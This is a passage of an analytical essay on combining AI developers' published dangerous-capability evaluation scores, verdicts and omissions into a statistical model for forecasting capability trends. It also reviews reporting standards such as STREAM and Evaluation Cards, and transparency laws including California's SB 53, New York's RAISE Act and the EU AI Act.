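A shared test of this kind is called an anchor evaluation. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of anchors. To measure how fast the price of AI services falls after adjusting for their rising quality, Zhu estimated quality from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Ten benchmarks served as anchors between older and newer models. Each needed at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and had to keep separating the later models. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulty and steepness fixed while estimating everything else.

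The standard errors of the resulting capability estimates have a median of 0.135 but range from 0.033 to 3.337, about a hundredfold difference. Much of this variation comes from how many scores each model has. The newest models have the smallest errors because developers and leaderboards test them most, although Zhu had expected them to be the hardest to measure because they saturate tests. A small model with a single biology result in its system card would probably have one of the large errors, and a table of capabilities without standard errors would not show this.

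Zhu also checked whether the anchors worked the same way for older and newer models of equal estimated capability. Six of the nine he could test did not, which could mean that newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it did change the distances between them. When the capability estimates were treated as exact, the quality-adjusted price fell by 59% a year with every anchor and by 32% without the six. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in the estimates, removing the six made a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

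Forecasters have the same problem, because a trend depends on the size of the gaps between models. Three successive models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 show steady progress. Changing the last capability to 4 leaves the ranking the same but makes the second gain twice the first.

Developers supplied 40% of the scores on Zhu's anchors and 19% of those on the other benchmarks. The anchors, which hold the scale together, are therefore more exposed to developers' offsets than the other benchmarks are.

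System cards offer a few candidate anchors: the Virology Capabilities Test in biology, and ExploitBench, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym in cybersecurity. On ExploitGym, Mythos 5.2 scored 39.2% and Astra 42.4%. With a steepness of 1, the gap is 0.13 units in Astra's favour, with a standard error of about 0.10. As with Alder and Birch, the gap reflects each company's settings as well as capability.

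Anthropic and OpenAI seem to share no in-house test of automated AI research. METR's time horizons come closest to a common measure, but the value for Mythos Preview is censored and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol is very uncertain.

### The same name for two tests

The two companies' capsid tests are also possible anchors. In both, models predict whether altered versions of a gene-therapy virus will assemble, but the tests differ in their scoring and inputs, as noted earlier.

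Anthropic uses AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sequence that assembles than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. OpenAI uses a rank correlation, which measures how closely the predicted order matches the true order. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect order gives 1. Astra's score of 0.528 is a moderately strong rank correlation, but as an AUROC it would be barely better than guessing.

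There is no fixed formula for converting one into the other. If the true outcomes are all yes or no, and a share q of them are yes, then

rank correlation = (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12 × q × (1 − q))

If half the sequences assemble, a correlation of 0.528 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. If only a tenth assemble, even perfect separation gives a correlation of 0.52, so 0.528 would be impossible. If the outcomes are degrees of success instead of yes or no, this conversion doesn't apply.

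The tests also give models different inputs, which makes the results harder to place on one scale. Anthropic's models don't get the labelled examples that OpenAI's do, and their test comes in five versions. In one, the model has only its own knowledge. In another, it also has ESM-2, a pretrained protein model. In the other three, it can train a protein model on different public datasets. An analyst should give each version its own difficulty and steepness, and can connect Anthropic's versions to OpenAI's test only through models tested on both. There seem to be no published results for such a model.

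When a company revises a test, the old and new versions also need separate difficulties and steepnesses.

### Adding verdicts and omissions

The fourth part of the model gives each kind of report its own factor in the likelihood. Let η = a × (θ + h_r − d) be the expected score on the logit scale.

| What the card reports | Factor |
|---|---|
| Exact score y | φ((logit(y) − η)/σ)/σ |
| Score between l and u | Φ((logit(u) − η)/σ) − Φ((logit(l) − η)/σ) |
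| Capability threshold not crossed | Φ((c_j − θ)/ω_j) |
| Capability threshold crossed | 1 − Φ((c_j − θ)/ω_j) |
| Evaluation left out | Φ(g + fθ) |
| Evaluation included | 1 − Φ(g + fθ), multiplied by the factor for its result |

φ and Φ are the bell-curve functions from earlier, and σ is the scatter of scores around their expected values. c_j is developer j's capability threshold on the scale of θ, and ω_j covers everything else that influences its judgement. The numbers g and f describe how the chance of an omission depends on capability, and each kind of evaluation needs its own pair. If an omission depends on the unseen score itself, the analyst needs one of the selection or pattern-mixture models described earlier.

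The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these factors, the probability of each capability under its developer's trend, and the probability of each developer's trend under the common trend. The analyst then adds prior distributions for the remaining unknowns, and software draws many sets of values consistent with the likelihood and the priors.

The first row fails for scores of exactly 0% or 100%, whose logits are infinite. Zhu moves such scores inwards by 0.1 percentage points, so that 0% becomes a logit of −6.9. Moving them by one point instead would give −4.6, a difference of 2.3 units that depends entirely on the analyst's choice. When the card gives the number of questions, it is better to use the count directly. If a model gets x of n independent questions right, the factor is

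n!/(x! (n − x)!) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Zero successes in 22 attempts then means that the success probability p is low. With real data, the analyst should also let p vary somewhat, because results depend on each model's particular strengths and weaknesses as well as on luck with the questions.

Benchmarks with few scores cause another problem. When Zhu gave each benchmark its own scatter, σ, the fit could pass exactly through the few scores on such a benchmark and treat them as free of error, so he had to use one σ for all 64 benchmarks. Many evaluations in system cards have only three or four published scores, so they would also need a shared σ or a strong prior.

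Verdicts alone also cannot identify the thresholds c_j. They show whether a developer's models crossed its own threshold, but not how that threshold compares with other developers' thresholds. A model reported as "not crossed" could therefore be more capable than a competitor's model reported as "crossed". Placing these verdicts on the common scale requires at least one shared score or an outside test of a model near the threshold.

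### Anthropic's capability trajectory

Anthropic already uses a pooled scale to judge whether its progress is speeding up. Its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index uses internal benchmark results and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130.

| Model | Index | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |

Anthropic considers the two models statistically indistinguishable. It compares them with a straight line fitted to its frontier models from before Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 is the first Opus-class model to lie above that line. Anthropic doesn't interpret this as an acceleration beyond the one it had already seen with Mythos Preview, though it calls the picture inconclusive.

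An outsider can check that the intervals overlap and use the chart to measure each model's distance from the line, but would need the internal scores to refit the scale. Anthropic's numbers aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public index, although outsiders could check whether that index also puts recent Claude models above their earlier trend. Anthropic recalculates the whole scale for each new card, so values from different cards shouldn't be combined into one series.

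The change in slope also depends on which models are included. Anthropic calculates it from frontier models only and excludes Opus 5 as non-frontier, even though its index is nominally the highest so far. It did the same with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so the practice is consistent, but readers need to know about it before comparing slopes.

The intervals may also be too narrow. To calculate them, Anthropic refits the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results don't vary much. For a simple average, the spread across such subsets is half the standard error from the choice of benchmarks. If the same holds for the index, and Anthropic doesn't rescale the spread, the interval for Opus 5 should be nearly 19 points wide instead of 9. Wider intervals would strengthen the conclusion that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 can't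 be distinguished, but weaken any claim about whether the trend's slope has changed.

### Is one dimension enough?

If capability were a single number, we would expect the better of two models to do better on every test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 don't fit this pattern well.

| Evaluation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 56% | 59% |
| Capsid packaging | | Matched or exceeded Mythos 5 |
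| Novel Compiler, a programming task | 85.3% | 80.9% |
| ExploitBench, share of steps completed | 78% | 70% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 132 | 99 |
| Firefox exploits | 221 of 250 | 131 of 250 |

The three-point difference in virology could easily be luck, but the difference on Firefox is too large for that, at more than nine standard errors if the trials are independent. A one-dimensional model could explain both results if Mythos 5 were slightly more capable and the Firefox test extremely steep. But a forecaster who saw only the general index would have expected Opus 5 to exploit about 88% of the Firefox crashes, as Mythos 5 did, and it exploited 52%.

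Anthropic reports that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity, and that the model became better at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Even "cyber capability" therefore combines separate skills. In biology, the length of the task seems to matter. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on the two-hour RNA task, but it was slightly behind on all but one measure when both models had 24 hours to improve on eight graded reports from earlier attempts.

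The pooled model can allow for this with a second ability:

logit(p) = a × (θ + h_r − d) + b × ψ

Here ψ is how much better or worse the model is in a given domain than expected from its general capability, and b is how strongly the evaluation depends on that domain.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures of this kind using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A structure with a single general ability predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.90. Adding an independent ability for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Also allowing the benchmark abilities to correlate with each other gave the best fit to the original data, but lowered the AUROC on held-out answers to 0.77. Extra dimensions can therefore improve predictions, but a close fit to the available scores is poor evidence that they do.

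The same study found that information about a model's contributor explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. This figure doesn't measure the offset h_r directly, because contributors also train their models differently. Many entries were variants of a few base models, and treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. The same problem arises in system cards with pairs that share one underlying model, such as Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6.

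Zhu could not determine how many dimensions his data needed, because too few models had taken the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used one dimension for simplicity, but their prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on software engineering, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a geography game that uses images. For dangerous capabilities, a reasonable compromise would be to estimate θ from general benchmarks and add one ψ each for biology, cybersecurity and AI research, with priors that keep each ψ small unless results from several tests deviate in the same direction.

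### What a fit would have to pass

No published work seems to have fitted the full model to dangerous capability reports. The studies by Ho and colleagues and by Zhu cover capability, difficulty and steepness, mostly on general benchmarks, but do not include verdicts or a model of omissions. Combining all four parts is therefore a proposal, and anyone who tried it would need to check the result in several ways.

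The most direct way to check the statistical model is to hide some published scores and see whether its intervals contain them. If it produces 90% intervals for 50 hidden scores, about 45 of the scores should fall inside. If the intervals are well calibrated and the errors are independent, 40 or fewer would fall inside only about 2% of the time. Developers don't omit results at random, so hiding scores at random is too easy a test. The analyst should also hide all the results of the newest AI model, hide the highest scores, and replace some exact scores with the verdicts that a less open developer would have given.

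Leaving out one developer at a time shows how much the common trend depends on each. If the average yearly gain changes sharply without Anthropic, the supposed industry trend is largely Anthropic's. The analyst can also hold back the omitted developer's anchor scores and try to predict them from everyone else's results. The prediction intervals should be wide, since the fit contains little information about a developer whose results were left out.

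Next, the analyst could vary the assumptions that the data can't test, for example by doubling the standard deviation of the offsets, removing suspicious anchors, and treating omissions as evidence of strong models, weak models or neither. Zhu's experience shows that rankings may barely move, so the analyst should compare the distances between models and the speed of progress under each set of assumptions. If the speed changes by more than the width of its interval, the interval leaves out the most important uncertainty.

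As a last check, the analyst could test the method on simulated system cards, where the true trend is known. Ho and colleagues did this for their simpler model by generating scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. Under moderate noise, when all models sped up, their method detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. Those simulations contained no verdicts or deliberate omissions, so false alarms could be more common with real system cards.

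## Which disclosures would reduce the uncertainty most?

Much of the pooled model exists to make up for missing numbers that developers already have. The invented six-model series illustrates how much disclosing those numbers would reduce the uncertainty. Without any assumptions about the missing results, its slope lies between 7.4 and 18.9 points per half-year, a range 11.4 points wide. One extra disclosure would narrow the range as follows.

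| The developer also publishes | Slope per half-year | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 7.4 to 18.9 | 11.4 |
| C's score, 31% | 8.0 to 18.0 | 10.0 |
| A verdict that D is below 50% | 7.4 to 17.4 | 10.0 |
| D's score, 45% | 8.7 to 17.3 | 8.6 |
| A band for F, 70% to 80% | 10.3 to 16.0 | 5.7 |
| F's score, 73% | 10.7 to 15.0 | 4.3 |

Disclosing a score narrows the range of possible slopes by the score's weight in the slope times the width of the interval it replaces. C and D have equally small weights, but D's score would narrow the range twice as much because D could have scored anything from 0% to 100%, while C's verdict had already ruled out half the scale. F's interval is as wide as C's, but its weight is five times as large, so its score would narrow the range five times as much. Only the two disclosures about F would raise the bottom of the range above 10, so either would confirm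 that progress is at least 10 points per half-year, even if scores sometimes fall.

Disclosing F's score narrows the range by 7.1 points while F is the newest model, but by only 3.6 points once the developer releases model G, because that release halves F's weight.

The cards already show that the first model to score above 50% was D or E. A forecaster who wants to date that first crossing therefore only needs to know whether D scored above 50%, and F's score would not help.

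### Five other things to ask for

Some of the most useful disclosures aren't scores. Each of these would replace an assumption that an analyst otherwise has to make.

| Disclosure | Assumption it removes | Effect in the invented series |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions and of correct answers | That luck played little part in the score | F's 73% has a standard error of 9.5 points with 22 questions and 1.4 with 1,000 |
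| The indicative threshold | A guess at what "above" and "below" mean | The range narrows from 17.1 to 11.4 points |
| Number of snapshots behind a maximum | That every score contains the same amount of luck | Seven points of luck in F's score would add 1.0 to the slope |
| A dated list of tests run, with a reason for each omission | That a blank has nothing to do with the score | If only F is missing, the range narrows from 7.1 points to between 1.4 and 2.9 |
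| One overlapping run when a test is replaced | That the old and new tests are equally hard | If E and F took a test that was 10 points easier, the slope would be 2.3 too high |

Disclosing the threshold would reduce the uncertainty most relative to the burden on developers. Suppose the cards reported only that C scored below, and F above, the same undisclosed threshold. A reader would then know only that F scored higher than C, and the slope could be anything from 1.7 to 18.9. Disclosing that the threshold is 50% would narrow that range by 5.7 points. Adding the exact scores of both C and D would narrow it further, but by less than that. Disclosing the threshold requires no new test and reveals nothing about how the models work.

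The number of snapshots alone is less useful, because the correction also depends on how strongly their scores are correlated. A developer could avoid the problem by publishing every snapshot's score, or at least the released version's score next to the maximum.

The list of tests helps most if readers believe the reasons in it, but even if they didn't, they would still learn which tests the developer had run. Dates matter because a developer that decided to drop a test before seeing the new model's score can't have been reacting to that score.

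An overlapping run of one model on both tests also has sampling error, almost 7 points if each test has 100 questions. Running two or three models on both tests would reduce that error and show whether a one-point difference on one test corresponds to a one-point difference on the other.

### Bands and auditors

If a developer has good reasons not to publish an exact score, a ten-point band is a good substitute. For F, the band provides 80% of the narrowing that the exact score would. In the censored likelihood, with a scatter of 10 points around the trend, the band keeps about 92% of the exact score's information. The developer should fix the edges of the bands before testing, so that it can't choose wide bands for the scores it would rather not discuss.

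Another option is to give all the scores to an auditor, who publishes only the trend. In the six-model series, the auditor could report the true slope of 12.5 points, which would remove all uncertainty about it. Outsiders could infer only a little about the hidden scores from the slope, since F could still be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. If F were the only hidden score, however, readers could calculate it from the slope, so the auditor would need to round the slope or give a range.

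Readers would have to trust the auditor, and current reports give them little basis for doing so. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, graded 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 0 to 2 on how fully they described nine aspects of the work. Average grades were highest for limitations (1.30) and lowest for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). The last two aspects would matter most if readers had to rely on an auditor's statement instead of published numbers. The grades cover only the reporting, so a low grade doesn't imply a poor evaluation.

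### STREAM and its audit

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, already covers part of this list for chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, comparison with a baseline, and interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version.

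For example, a report earns the minimum credit for sample size by stating how many questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the original length and how the developer chose the subset. Full credit for thresholds requires stating the score ranges that would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the developer set them before running the test. Other criteria cover which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how many runs produced a result. The information has to be in the report, so a human baseline in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count.

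If a detail is too sensitive to publish, a developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. The standard does not penalise the developer for leaving the detail out.

STREAM has an important gap for forecasters. Most of its criteria apply to the tests in a report, and none covers tests the developer ran but left out. A company could therefore improve its average grade by dropping a badly documented test. STREAM also has no criterion for an overlapping run when a test changes.

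*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, and all three predate STREAM. Two analysts graded most tests independently and settled disagreements in a meeting with a third, but only one analyst did the first round for Gemini. The analysts then sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

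At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. The best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and 8 were fully met. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying each other. For instance, Gemini's report gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

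All three reports missed the same seven criteria. The analysts single out example questions, full descriptions of elicitation, and the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The last resembles the threshold disclosure discussed above, but it concerns how results combine into a judgement. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests.

Progress can be hidden when a system card doesn't say which version of a test was used. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. On the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. A forecaster who relied only on the system card's figures would have recorded no improvement.

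The audit is small and describes practice in early 2025. Its analysts had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* cites analyses that found reporting was getting worse. Repeating the audit on the 2026 cards would be more useful than either of these assessments.

### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers filling in a template. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead collects results that are already public and marks what is missing. Its database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It records each score with the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule, so that results from differently scored versions of a test aren't combined in one series. It also shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores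 from different sources are comparable.

More than 96% of the results Ghosh and colleagues checked lacked at least one basic setting. They found 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported. On average, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings for these, and developers supplied none. For 98.2% of all combinations, only one party had reported a result, so few allow the comparisons between developers' and outsiders' scores described earlier.

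In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. I would be careful with that figure, because the cut-off ignores sampling error, and scores on a short test can differ by that much by chance. The database also consists largely of general benchmarks, and some of its gaps may come from how it collects results.

It does have a field for recording whether a benchmark is in use, retired or superseded. This is the closest thing in either proposal to a list of dropped tests, but the field is so far empty for every benchmark, and developers would have to fill it in voluntarily.

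### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the report includes summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. Companies earning less than $500 million face less stringent requirements, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

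A company can summarize its results with a verdict alone, so this wording doesn't require it to publish a score. The law also does little about truncation. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, but these summaries are confidential and, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters, exempt from public records requests. The state may therefore learn about a powerful internal model long before forecasters do.

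Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough to control these risks. For a forecaster's purposes, SB 53 doesn't guarantee much transparency either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring the act into line with California's law, so it probably won't require public scores as it stands. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act. The department may be able to specify what disclosures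 must contain, and sample sizes and thresholds would be a modest start.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal despite the similar name, calls for public reports to include this evidence. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the act, calls for less public disclosure. Under the version published in July 2025, companies that sign its safety chapter send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary can describe results at a high level, without scores. The AI Office could in principle act as the auditor and publish bands or trends from the reports it receives.

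The full title of the FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026.

### The case against publishing more

Some details of these evaluations could help an attacker, as McCaslin and colleagues accept. The audit of the three reports suggests that this risk may explain why developers say so little about elicitation. It is a strong reason to withhold prompts, methods and test questions, but a much weaker reason to withhold a sample size, a threshold or the number of snapshots. An exact score might attract attackers to a capable model, but a public verdict that the model is Critical in cybersecurity attracts them at least as effectively. If the concern is temporary, for instance because safeguards are not yet ready, a developer could publish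 the score a few months later.

Developers also worry about contamination, but they can publish a score without publishing the questions. The audit's analysts argue that releasing even a single example question, redacted where necessary, is far less risky than releasing the test. Keeping a test private also has drawbacks. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI companies, customers and regulators. Hiding a benchmark's questions and weighting made scores match customers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few. They offer this as a hypothesis, since the simulation simplifies a great deal.

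Cost is a fair objection to some requests. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that reporting a rigorous evaluation takes little extra work, and many criteria can be met in a few sentences. An overlapping run of an automated test usually costs little compared with developing a model, but repeating a months-long human trial just to connect two series would be hard to justify.

Readers may misinterpret numbers, for example by comparing scores from different versions of a test. OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6 addressed this problem for tests of disallowed content by publishing fresh scores for an older model next to the new model's. This is the overlapping run proposed above, and it prevents the mistake better than withholding the older scores would.

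Context such as human experts' scores would also help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's report compared the model only with other Gemini models. The audit's analysts added human experts' scores and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

I am more troubled by the objection that developers who have to list every test they run may run fewer, to avoid embarrassing entries. A rule that covers only reporting would then leave everyone, including the developer, knowing less. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum set of tests and letting developers report only the number of exploratory tests. They would then have to choose the required tests and revise the set as models saturate them.
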